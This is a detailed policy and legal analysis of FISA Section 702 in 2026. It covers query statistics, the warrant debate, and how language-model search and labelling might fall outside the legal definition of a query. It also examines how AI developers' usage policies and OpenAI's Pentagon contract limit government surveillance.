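In March 2026 the FISA Court issued another opinion about filters, but the public knows of the opinion only through press reports. According to New York Times and Washington Post reporting summarised by the Brennan Center, the FBI had been using a second, similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had tools like it. The court reportedly objected that such filters let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the legally required approvals, justifications or records. The court still approved the programme for another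 year, according to a WIRED story relayed in VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026).

The 2024 act set a 180-day deadline for reviewing significant FISA Court opinions for declassification. The government released the court's March 2025 opinion, which disclosed the first filter, two days before its deadline. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the deadline for the 2026 opinion passed on 13 September without a release. In October Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff gave the administration until 6 November to explain the delay and name the officials responsible. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. The opinion was still unpublished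 on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

### What the query counts measure

The FBI's reported US-person queries have fallen enormously since 2021:

| Year to the end of November | US-person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures count distinct search terms, not searches or people. If ten agents search for the same email address, it counts once. If one agent searches for an American's name, passport number and three email addresses, that counts as five. A batch search containing one American and 49 foreigners counts as 50.

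The government began removing duplicates when it published the 2022 figure. It had originally put the 2021 total at up to 3.4 million, so the new method explains only a small part of the fall. The 2021 figure is also unusual because batch jobs in one investigation of foreign hackers account for most of that year's increase.

FBI queries of Americans' data under Section 702 rose by about a third in 2025, although the total remained far below earlier levels. At least 3,934 of that year's query terms concerned Americans who were targets or subjects of FBI investigations, and another 786 were mainly meant to protect the person being searched for, such as a possible victim of hacking. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* cites an FBI letter to Congress showing that only 28% of queries that year returned any Section 702 information, down from 38% in 2024.

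Sensitive queries rose much faster, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. These queries concern political, media and religious organisations or people prominent in them. The increase does not prove misuse, since foreign governments also hack and threaten such people, but outside overseers should examine changes like this.

The 2024 total omits uses of the first filter, and if the press reports are right, the 2025 total omits uses of the second. The omitted uses could be numerous. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff ran Section 702 queries in the year after the reforms. If each had used a filter to look up five different Americans, that would have added at least 7,500 queries, more than the official total for 2024.

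The NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center together reported using 7,724 US-person terms to search the contents of messages in 2025, slightly more than the FBI, although the debate concentrates on the FBI. The NSA's lawyers must approve its terms in advance, but most of the 2024 restrictions on queries apply only to the FBI. This also matters for the limits that AI developers set, because the NSA is the agency that Anthropic was reportedly willing to let use Claude on FISA material.

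### Does a query need a warrant?

The audits show whether officials followed the query rules. Many critics think the rules themselves are inadequate because they leave the decision to the executive branch. Courts disagree on whether the Fourth Amendment requires more.

In 2011 federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident living in Brooklyn, as he tried to travel abroad to join militants. He pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge, and the government later disclosed that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals held that the government had not needed a warrant to collect his messages incidentally. Two other appeals courts have also held that incidental collection does not require a warrant.

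The Second Circuit treated a later query for an American's messages as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must itself be reasonable. It sent the case back to the trial court to establish what queries officials had run. In a decision released in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the queries had required a warrant, but she refused to suppress the evidence because officials had acted in good faith.

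The FISA Court judges the programme as a whole. It does not require a warrant for each search of lawfully collected messages, provided that the rules on targeting, minimization and queries together protect Americans well enough. Even when it found the FBI's practices unconstitutional in 2018, the remedy it favoured was to make agents write down their reasons for a search.

This dispute is a version of the disagreement over whether analysing lawfully obtained data can be a search. The FISA Court's position matters more in practice, because the court approves the procedures that agencies follow every day and the Second Circuit's rulings do not bind it. Agencies therefore continue to run queries without warrants.

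The government can collect the messages without a warrant because the target is a foreigner abroad. Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that this reason no longer applies when an agent searches for an American's messages. The Brennan Center adds that the filters show why the FBI and the Justice Department cannot be trusted to supervise themselves. It wants agents to get a warrant, or an individual FISA order based on probable cause, before they read Americans' messages.

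Opponents reply that agents often run queries early, when they have a lead but not enough evidence for probable cause. A warrant rule could stop them from discovering a plot or warning a victim. An exception for people who consent would cover some victims, but not those the FBI has yet to identify.

The number of warrants might be manageable if agents needed one only to read the results. If 28% of the 7,413 terms in 2025 returned results, agents would have needed about 2,100 warrants, or fewer if several terms concerned the same person. That would still be a large increase for the FISA Court, whose probable-cause orders covered about 606 targets that year.

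In 2024 a House amendment to adopt a warrant rule failed on a tied vote of 212 to 212. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) opposes the latest reform bills as repackaged versions of proposals that Congress rejected in 2024. A tie is a weak basis for treating the matter as settled, especially since the House voted before the filters became known.

### The lapse and the debate over renewal

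Collection has continued since Section 702 expired in June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders and directives to companies remain in force until their own expiry dates. Companies must still comply, and the FISA Court can still supervise the programme. The Brennan Center calculates that the court's March 2026 approval lasts until 17 March 2027.

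If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need an individual order based on probable cause for each foreign target whose communications it wants to collect in the United States. It could not realistically obtain hundreds of thousands of these orders. In June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have officials identify other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Letting the law expire might therefore move some surveillance to a programme with less judicial oversight.

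In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Mark Warner, Himes's counterpart on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was also pushing for renewal before the new Congress met. Civil liberties groups asked for a warrant or other court order before officials search for Americans' private communications. Of the bills before Congress, H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, while S. 3893 would require a warrant for US-person queries.

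## When a machine's search counts as a query

A warrant rule for US-person queries would apply only to searches that count as queries, as do the approvals and audits that Congress added in 2024. The government collects Section 702 messages without deciding that any particular American deserves attention. As the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law points out, nobody knows what a stored message says, or who took part in it, until a query retrieves it. The query is therefore the first point at which an official needs a reason to read an American's messages. If an analyst could learn the same things from a language model without running a query, no official would need such a reason.

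### The legal definition

FISA defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored communications of or concerning US persons, including both their contents and details such as who wrote to whom. The information must be unminimized, meaning that the agency hasn't yet applied its rules on deletion and masking. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, likens a query to finding a word in a document with Ctrl-F.

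Any query, whether or not it looks for a US person, must generally have a foreign intelligence purpose, terms that are not overly broad, and a recorded justification based on facts.

An analyst has to justify a query before running it, because someone who had already seen the results could use them to find a reason. The FBI's written rules once made that possible, since they required staff to state their factual basis before opening the results but not before running the query. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* explains that the 2024 rules required the statement before the query, a practice the FBI had already begun in late 2023.

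Other safeguards apply only when a query uses a US-person term. The law requires agencies to keep a record of these terms, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) found that the FBI's procedures did not meet this requirement. Queries that use these terms also need advance approval from the NSA's lawyers or an FBI supervisor. A request to a language model can be a query without containing a US-person term.

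### What the FISA Court approved

On 11 April 2023, the court approved new NSA rules under which a machine's "processing" of Section 702 data is not a query. Processing includes any step needed to make intercepted data intelligible and any action a machine initiates to "identify, curate, label, or organize" it. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023) gives labelling and indexing as examples and notes that analysts often cannot search data until a system has processed it.

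There are two exceptions. An action is not processing if it presents information for human inspection, or if, without human inspection, it produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

FISA's definition of a query contains no exemption for processing, but the court allowed one because it saw retrieval as the essence of a query. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the judges reasoned that data a machine has only made searchable has no effect until someone retrieves or uses it. They still thought some automated steps could be harmful. An algorithm could put an American on a no-fly list without anyone reading a message, and the second exception deals with such cases.

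The court applied the same reasoning to a classified NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from a larger pool. Analysts still had to run ordinary queries to see what the smaller datasets contained, and those datasets were less likely to include information about Americans. The court considered this processing far less intrusive than human reading and thought it might even protect privacy.

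In April 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes Section 702 data as it arrives. Analysts have to opt in to the tool when they submit a query, and it then returns only information related to the query's terms. The CIA's query rules had no exemption for processing, but the court decided that the tool's automatic processing did not count as a query under them. By March 2025 the CIA had new query rules, while the NSA's were identical to ones the court had already approved (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2025). The NSA's exemption was therefore probably still in force.

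The government has redacted the details of the CIA tool and disclosed little beyond its purpose, which ODNI (2024) describes as more efficient processing of Section 702 information. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* infers that the tool is probably similar to a search engine enhanced with a large language model. The paper bases this on the fact that data is processed on arrival, on leaked NSA documents that show search-engine-like features, and on reports that intelligence agencies are investing heavily in language models. This evidence is thin, because an ordinary search engine also indexes documents before anyone searches them, and the leaked documents date from 2013 or earlier.

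Anything the court has written about AI in the programme remains classified, according to Patel in Just Security. The judges may not know about every system. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, by former government officials, urged Congress to ask whether the court had received a full description of the AI in use. The court's March 2026 opinion on filtering tools may clarify where a query begins, but the public cannot read it. The American Prospect (2026) reported in May that Senator Wyden had secured a commitment on the opinion's release, which he had proposed as a condition of a short extension of Section 702.

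### Searching by meaning

A traditional search engine records which documents contain each word, so a search for "protest" returns documents with that word in them. In a search by meaning, a language model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents what the document is about. The system does the same to the request and returns the documents whose numbers are most similar to the request's.

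Suppose an American nurse writes to a friend abroad who is a Section 702 target: "Forty of us at the courthouse at noon. I have the permit and the megaphones." An analyst asks, "Who is organising protests?" The message shares no words with the question, so a keyword search would miss it.

Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, but two are enough to show the principle. In this example, the first number represents how much a text concerns public gatherings and the second how much it concerns cooking. The request might be (0.9, 0.1), the nurse's message (0.8, 0.2), and someone else's recipe (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two strings of numbers, which is 0.99 for the request and the nurse's message but only 0.22 for the request and the recipe. The nurse's message therefore goes to the top of the results, and a model can read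 it and name her as a likely organiser, even though nobody searched for her by name.

### Case 5 under the definition

The analyst in case 5 types a request, and the system uses it to fetch messages and report what they show. This is fairly clearly a query, because the words of the request are terms in the ordinary sense, and showing the results to a person takes the search outside the NSA's exemption for processing. It shouldn't matter if the model runs a dozen searches of its own, because the court treated everything from the search terms to the retrieval as a single action. It would probably still be a query if the analyst received only a list of names, since the list is also information for human inspection.

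So the three conditions apply, and an interest in people just because they organise protests does not meet them. An analyst who suspected a foreign government of funding protests might have a proper purpose, but a request for every organiser in the database would still look too broad.

The request names no American, though, so the extra safeguards for US-person terms probably don't apply. An NSA analyst might not need a lawyer's approval. At the FBI, the request might not need a supervisor's approval or appear in the published count of US-person queries. The Justice Department did decide that the FBI's filter for picking a participant from a list counted as a query, even though users typed nothing. But those users had chosen a particular person, whereas in case 5 the model chooses.

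An agency could go further by having the model do its analysis in advance. Suppose a model reads every message on arrival and attaches labels to the people in it, such as "probably organises protests". Labelling is processing under the NSA's definition, so no analyst would need to justify it as a query. An analyst who later asked for everyone with that label would be running a query, but by then the model would have assessed everybody. The definition of a query doesn't clearly prevent this, though other rules might, such as the Pentagon's limits on monitoring activities that the First Amendment protects. Nothing public shows that an agency does this.

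### Human observability as the threshold

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* defends the court's approach with a theory of human observability, starting from Kerr's idea that a search occurs when information is exposed to human observation. Many scholars conclude that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by itself, because any harm depends on what people do with the information. The no-fly list is a counterexample, since an automated system could keep someone off a plane with no human involved.

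The note therefore proposes a broader test, based on whether information has left the automated system in a form that people can observe, such as text on a screen or a new name on a no-fly list. Information that stays inside the system does not meet the test, however much a machine has analysed it. Meeting the test means only that an action deserves legal scrutiny, and a court would still have to decide whether the action was reasonable. Kerr leaves AI-based queries out of his analysis because it is so hard to see how such systems reach their results. The note argues that this difficulty matters less if courts concentrate on what goes into a system and what comes out.

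The theory has a practical advantage, because agencies must decode and index intercepted data before they can use it. An analyst could hardly give specific reasons for searching messages that nobody can read yet.

According to the note, the query rules also keep AI out of the final step, because an automated query would need a factual justification before the system had seen any protected data, and current AI probably can't provide one. That seems too confident, since a model given an informant's tip could write a plausible justification from the tip alone. It is less clear whether the court would accept a justification that no person had written.

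The main objection to the theory is that a model can draw conclusions about millions of people before any human looks. Each label affects what the agency can do next, even if a defender is right that a label nobody has read has harmed nobody. An analyst who knows nothing about the nurse would otherwise have no reason to search for her, but once she is labeled, one successful request or a later decision to relax the access rules will produce her name. If the label is wrong, nobody will notice while it stays inside the system.

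A label could also affect people without anyone seeing it. For example, the system might put messages from people it has labelled at the top of an analyst's reading list. This is arguably an affirmative use of the label, but it could also be seen as only organising the data, which the exemption allows.

The note argues that this is less of a concern for Section 702 data, which it considers much narrower than the contents of a phone. In *Hasbajrami*, the Second Circuit worried that querying so large a store of messages could begin to resemble using a general warrant, which lets officers search almost anyone they like. The note replies that agencies choose their targets for foreign intelligence, so the messages they obtain will show only a small part of an American's life. This is less reassuring now that models can often infer people's politics from what they write about other subjects.

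Counting a machine's search as a query only when a person can see the results is sensible for indexing and translation, but too permissive for judgments about individuals. A better rule might require a justification before a system infers a sensitive trait, even if no one plans to look at the result.

### Retention limits

Patel argues in Just Security that language models also weaken three safeguards on messages that agencies have already collected. One is the limit on how long agencies may keep the messages. Under the rules, agencies are expected to delete most information about Americans after five years, but a senior official can extend this period by determining in writing that the information serves an authorised foreign intelligence requirement.

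Agencies have never had enough staff to write such justifications for everything they collect. A model could draft them in huge numbers, and an official might approve them with little thought. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially valuable, hoping that a model will later find connections a person would miss. The five-year limit would remain, but it would apply to much less data.

Models therefore make this kind of evasion easier, but agencies may not attempt it. The official still has to sign, and there is no public evidence that officials approve such justifications in bulk. A model could also help an agency comply by finding irrelevant messages about Americans and proposing them for deletion well before five years are up.

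Logging would help auditors detect approvals made without proper review. An official who spent five minutes on each determination could review 96 in an eight-hour day, or 24,000 in a year of 250 working days. If the log showed that one official had approved 200,000 in a year, an auditor would know that the official had not read them properly. Logging alone would not stop such approvals. Someone would also need the power to reject them, or a rule would have to cap how many one official may sign.

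### Masked names

Some intelligence reports use a label such as "USP1" in place of a person's name. A reader who wants the name must ask the agency that produced the report, which decides whether the reader needs it and records the request. Patel argues that a model could work out the name from details in a set of reports, without anyone making a request. The guess could then influence which databases officials search, or end up in an FBI investigation or an immigration case.

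The re-identification studies show that this is possible, but not how often it would work on intelligence reports, which may contain fewer personal details than the online posts and interviews that researchers used. Success would also depend on whether the model could search the web or other databases. A knowledgeable analyst could always guess at a masked name, but a model can do so for every report. A wrong guess may do more harm than a correct one, because it directs suspicion at someone who was never in the report.

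A log of everything the model read and wrote would restore much of the missing paper trail. Software could compare the names in the model's answers with those in the reports and alert an auditor whenever an answer included a name that the reports did not. But the reader would already have seen the name by then, and the present rules require approval first. To preserve that protection, the system would have to withhold any name it had inferred until the agency that produced the report approved its release.

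### Query logs

Patel's third argument is that the rules on US-person queries depend on someone typing an identifier and the system recording it. But a model can find the nurse from a general description, or generate and refine its own search terms. Patel concludes that a model can evade limits on access to specific Americans' information "by accessing all Americans' information."

The argument is right that a model can escape the safeguards that depend on a US-person term. An auditor checking the records for Americans' names would find only the words "protest organisers". But a request for protest organisers still has to meet the three conditions for queries.

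Logging every action would, in principle, fill that gap. The log could include the analyst's request, each search the model ran, each message it opened and the answer it gave. But the log could be too long for auditors to read without software, which they would also have to check. Justice Department lawyers reviewed roughly 9,000 FBI queries in the year after the 2024 reforms. If each query had led a model to open 1,000 messages, the log would have had about nine million entries for messages alone.

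A more useful log might record every American whose name or messages the system showed to an analyst, whatever the analyst had typed. Auditors could then review those results as they now review US-person queries. But the system would have to identify who was American, and it would make mistakes.

Even with a complete log, an auditor couldn't fully explain why a model picked one person over another. Patel notes that developers can't reliably check a model's reasoning from the inside, and that the same question can produce materially different answers, so an auditor who repeated the request might get different names. Intelligence standards also require analysts to document their sources, and Patel doubts that language models can comply, because they generate text from statistical patterns. This is less of a problem when a system retrieves particular messages and cites them, as it could in case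 5, because an auditor could at least read the nurse's message and judge whether it supported the conclusion.

These safeguards are weaker still for communications collected overseas under Executive Order 12333, because agencies can collect them without starting from a specific target. Under one such programme, SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. According to Patel, the FBI has no specific rules for querying such material to find Americans and needs only to have a "valid purpose" and comply with the law in general. If the nurse's messages were in that material, an FBI agent could search for her name without the supervisor's approval that Section 702 requires.

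## What the developers' prohibitions say and cover

Surveillance law mostly regulates how agencies obtain and retrieve data, and largely leaves the analysis of that data unregulated. AI developers' usage policies can cover this analysis because they regulate what customers do with a model. How much they cover depends on their wording, which Anthropic and OpenAI both revised in the autumn of 2026.

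### The published usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November, forbids customers to track people without their consent by monitoring such things as their movements, online activities or communications. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit attempts to compromise other people's privacy and add a list of specific bans. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* is briefer and deals with the subject in its rules on what content customers may generate or distribute. The main provisions compare as follows:

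| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | No tracking "without that person's consent" | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private or sensitive information without people's authorisation | No content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" |
| Biometrics | No facial recognition to track people, and no inferring race or political opinions from biometric data | No "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | No use of biometrics "without legally-required consent" |
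| Profiling | No scoring of "trustworthiness or social behavior" without notice or consent, and no dossiers meant to surveil or harm people | No classifying people by their behaviour or traits, including "inferring sensitive attributes" | No use of personal data "without legally-required consent" |

The tracking rules protect foreigners as well as Americans, however many people are tracked. Google's rule on biometrics and personal data requires consent only where the law does, so it repeats the law, but Google's ban on tracking doesn't depend on what the law requires.

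Anthropic's policy is the most explicit about analysis. Its tracking ban covers both real-time monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data". Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, describes the emphasis on past data as new and explains that searching old logs or chats to follow particular people breaks the rule just as live tracking does. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the revisions as clarifications and says the company drew on surveillance misuse it had observed over the past year.

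That wording matters a great deal for government customers because the conventional legal view is that an agency may study lawfully obtained data however it likes. Anthropic's rule applies whether the agency intercepted the data, bought it or has held it for years.

The policy also forbids using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" about whom the police should investigate, arrest or charge, and explicitly prohibits predictive policing. In 2025 Anthropic removed exceptions for back-office tools and analytical applications from its law enforcement rules, because customers had found it hard to tell what the rules allowed. The company said this changed only the wording.

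The policy still permits some analysis, including work on "aggregated or anonymized" data. An agency could argue that phone locations without names are anonymized, though the argument is weak now that a model can often supply the names. The permission also doesn't apply if the analysis serves a prohibited purpose.

A more important exception allows Anthropic to sign contracts with governments that "tailor use restrictions" to an agency's mission and legal powers, if the company judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. These contracts can change the published terms, and the public may never see the new ones. Anthropic previously described an exception that let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence but kept the ban on domestic surveillance. The current clause does not say that this ban must stay in place, so the policy itself would not stop Anthropic from loosening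 it for a government customer.

The policies also differ in which products they cover. Anthropic's covers its own apps, developers who build on Claude, customers who get Claude through cloud providers or resellers, and the people who use the resulting products. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules by buying from Amazon or Google. OpenAI's rules forbade military use in 2023, but the Pentagon used its models through Microsoft's Azure service, which had different policies, according to TechRadar. OpenAI now requires services to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. It is unclear whether this requirement affects Microsoft, which had its own licence to the technology.

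### OpenAI's exceptions for governments

OpenAI prohibits any use of its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence "without our review and approval". It can also grant particular partners exceptions to other rules, case by case. A police force that used an ordinary account to profile people without approval would violate both this rule and the ban on profiling.

Approved customers must still follow the principles for national security partnerships that OpenAI published in July. These prohibit mass domestic surveillance, which they define partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". The definition also covers retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights.

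This is broader than the government's usual understanding of the term because it includes analysis as well as collection and protects everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign students and other visa holders. But "unauthorized" is a weak restriction on a government, which can usually point to some legal authority for what it does. Gizmodo relayed the same criticism of an earlier OpenAI policy against "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might not have ruled out legal monitoring. The current usage policies remove this ambiguity for ordinary customers by requiring the authorization of the people concerned, but the principles bring it back for the customers with the most power to conduct surveillance.

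Similarly, the usage policies ban all inference of sensitive attributes, whereas the principles prohibit it only when someone infers such traits about identifiable people and uses them to disadvantage those people. An approved agency could perhaps label a million people by political opinion, as long as it did not use the labels.

OpenAI expects its decisions on individual partnerships to form a body of precedent, "like a common law system". It plans to share those precedents within the company, so outsiders will know the principles but not necessarily how OpenAI applies them.

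### What "all lawful uses" means

An all-lawful-uses clause doesn't settle who decides what the law permits, and in practice the agency's own lawyers decide first. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for how buying data complies with the Fourth Amendment. An agency that has concluded that such purchases are lawful will therefore read the clause as allowing a model to analyse the purchased data.

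Such a belief can be wrong for years. For about a decade, the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under Section 215, FISA's business records provision, and the FISA Court repeatedly approved the programme in secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute had never authorised it. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, a developer whose model had analysed those records would have had little basis for objecting before 2015, even if it had known about the programme.

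OpenAI also does not claim the right to decide whether government conduct is lawful. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) assigns those decisions to authorised agencies and official oversight bodies. The company offered those bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits to help with that work.

If a contract allows police all lawful uses, the uses it permits change with the law. *Chatrie* therefore narrowed all such contracts, and they become more permissive when a president rescinds a restriction on surveillance.

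A clear ban on analysing purchased data could still apply in a contract that permits all lawful uses, because American courts generally give a specific contract term priority over a general one. But a ban defined by existing law may prohibit nothing that the law doesn't already prohibit, which is the central difficulty with OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

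The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contacted Emil Michael one day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. Within 24 hours they had a framework for an agreement that included the "all lawful use" wording Anthropic had resisted. OpenAI published excerpts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and additions on 2 March. The full contract may contain definitions or exceptions that change what the excerpts mean.

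The first excerpt lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The department presumably sets its own operational requirements, so the phrase is unlikely to restrain it.

The next provision requires the department to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose when it handles private information in intelligence activities. The department already had to follow all of these, so the main effect of listing them is that violating one would also breach the contract.

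The original excerpt then prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Each part of that phrase weakens the ban:

- Almost any rule is a constraint. Monitoring that requires a supervisor's approval and an annual review is arguably not "unconstrained", however many people it covers.
- "Private information" may leave out anything that is for sale, since the Pentagon's procedures treat data that the public can buy as publicly available. Axios' *Scoop* noted that this wording would have left purchased location, browsing and financial data "up for grabs".
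- The ending refers back to the same laws, so monitoring that complies with them may not breach the clause.

Another provision repeats existing law by barring domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow. That act, passed in 1878, generally prevents the military from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution authorises it.

After criticism from users and its own employees, OpenAI negotiated two more sentences. Altman conceded that the company had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Axios, the two sides had agreed on the new wording by 2 March but had not yet signed it.

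The first new sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and states the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

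This is an improvement because it names the source of data that the government's idea of mass surveillance leaves out. It also omits the word "mass", so read literally, it protects even a single American. How much it forbids in practice depends on its qualifiers.

### Testing the qualifiers

**"Consistent with applicable laws"** may mean that a ban on domestic surveillance fits with the laws listed, or that the ban covers only surveillance those laws forbid. Under the second reading, the sentence adds nothing to those laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised the amended wording because of how the government interprets this phrase.

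The second sentence is the best argument for the stronger meaning. The Pentagon believes it may lawfully buy data about Americans, so if the clause banned only unlawful surveillance, the words about commercially acquired information would prohibit almost nothing under the Pentagon's view of the law. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a contract pointless.

Taken literally, however, the strong reading would stop the department from using the system to investigate one American officer suspected of selling secrets, even with a court order. The Pentagon probably didn't intend that, and a judge who agreed might look for a narrower meaning. A Pentagon official also told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", which suggests the official didn't think the department had given up anything valuable.

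The words **"intentionally" and "deliberate"** may exempt surveillance of Americans that an agency expects but does not aim for, such as incidental collection under Section 702. Laperruque applies this reasoning to the military's purchase of data from the Muslim prayer app. If only 1% of the app's 98 million users were Americans, the purchase would have included data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking of them.

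The excuse is much weaker in case 2. If an agency buys location data for an American city and asks who attended protests there, it can hardly call the Americans in the answer incidental. It would have a better argument if it had bought worldwide data to look for foreign agents and found the protesters along the way. The qualifiers therefore matter most when an agency has a plausible foreign purpose.

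**"Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring"** may not cover analysis. Laperruque notes that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting communications, not searching what it has collected. The clause mentions the "use" of purchased data, which suggests that the parties had analysis in mind, but it covers use only as a means of tracking, surveillance or monitoring. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" might require activity that continues over time. A single request for a list of everyone who visited a mosque and then booked a flight might not qualify.

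**"Personal or identifiable information"** leaves room for dispute about data without names. Phone location data, for example, is often linked only to an advertising ID. This data is identifiable in the ordinary sense, especially to someone with a capable AI model, but an agency could claim that it becomes identifiable only when an analyst tries to identify someone.

Carson also found it odd that the second sentence records what "the Department understands" instead of stating a prohibition directly. This seems a smaller problem, because a court will usually give great weight to what two parties write down about how one of them understands a term. The published excerpts don't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "deliberate", and definitions would have resolved more of the uncertainty.

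### Which agencies the agreement binds

The agreement does not cover agencies outside the Department of Defense, such as the FBI or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, nor does it cover all of the department. OpenAI reports that the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", will not use the service, and that any work for them would require "a new agreement". Axios quotes Altman as calling this "a follow-on modification". The difference could matter, since modifying an existing contract may attract less attention than signing a new one. Neither of the two added sentences excludes the intelligence agencies.

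OpenAI had earlier described the boundary differently. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, told Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, that the contract didn't cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of federal law under which the NSA and CIA generally operate. Only some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work falls under Title 50, so a limit based on Title 50 would leave the agency free to use the models for the rest, while a limit based on which agency uses the models would exclude it altogether.

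Neither version clearly covers Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer-app data but is a combat command, not an intelligence agency. Laperruque calls the exclusion meaningful, but asks whether intelligence staff could use the models through a joint task force or have another part of the department run requests for them.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI and the NSA have since reached an agreement. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, describes expanding work with the US government, but neither it nor OpenAI's August announcement on oversight mentions a deal with the NSA. This is only weak evidence that no deal exists, because the parties might keep one secret. The July principles would not rule out a deal, because they do not exclude intelligence operations.

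### OpenAI's defence of the contract

OpenAI argues that its agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. It says other developers relied mainly on usage policies, whereas it combines contract terms with technical controls and its own security-cleared staff. It says it could also end the contract if the government broke the terms. Executives and researchers made some of this defence in posts on X (The Intercept, 2026). The posts may show what OpenAI believed it had agreed to, but they do not bind the Pentagon.

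OpenAI is confident partly because the department said that it regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. This assurance is less reassuring than it sounds because the government excludes so much from the term "mass domestic surveillance".

The published excerpts offer little support for OpenAI's claim that the contract fixes surveillance laws and policies as they stood at signing. They give an exact date for one Pentagon directive, from January 2023, but it concerns autonomous weapons. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names, and Congress has amended both laws many times since. The excerpts cite Executive Order 12333 without a date and refer to "applicable" Pentagon directives, which would normally mean the ones in force when someone uses the system. Another part of the contract may settle the point.

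Even if OpenAI is right, freezing the legal standard as it stood in February would stop the government from weakening it but wouldn't close the gaps that existed then. Agencies were already buying data without warrants.

Brown thought the original wording left too many questions open, and he supported the revision. He added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies. In July OpenAI endorsed legislation on domestic surveillance and said its principles apply to its existing work for the department. But a principle OpenAI adopts on its own does not change a contract unless the department accepts it.

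### What Anthropic refused and what it accepted

In its lawsuit against the Defense Department, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic described its usage policy as conveying that Claude should not be used for "surveillance of Americans en masse". The policy's wording also protects individuals and foreigners. Anthropic was evidently prepared to give up much of that wider protection for the Pentagon and keep the narrower ban.

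Amodei wrote that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had never been part of Anthropic's contracts with the department. He listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude, and supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Counterintelligence can mean investigating an American suspected of spying, so Anthropic was not objecting to all domestic surveillance, and its objection depended heavily on the word "mass".

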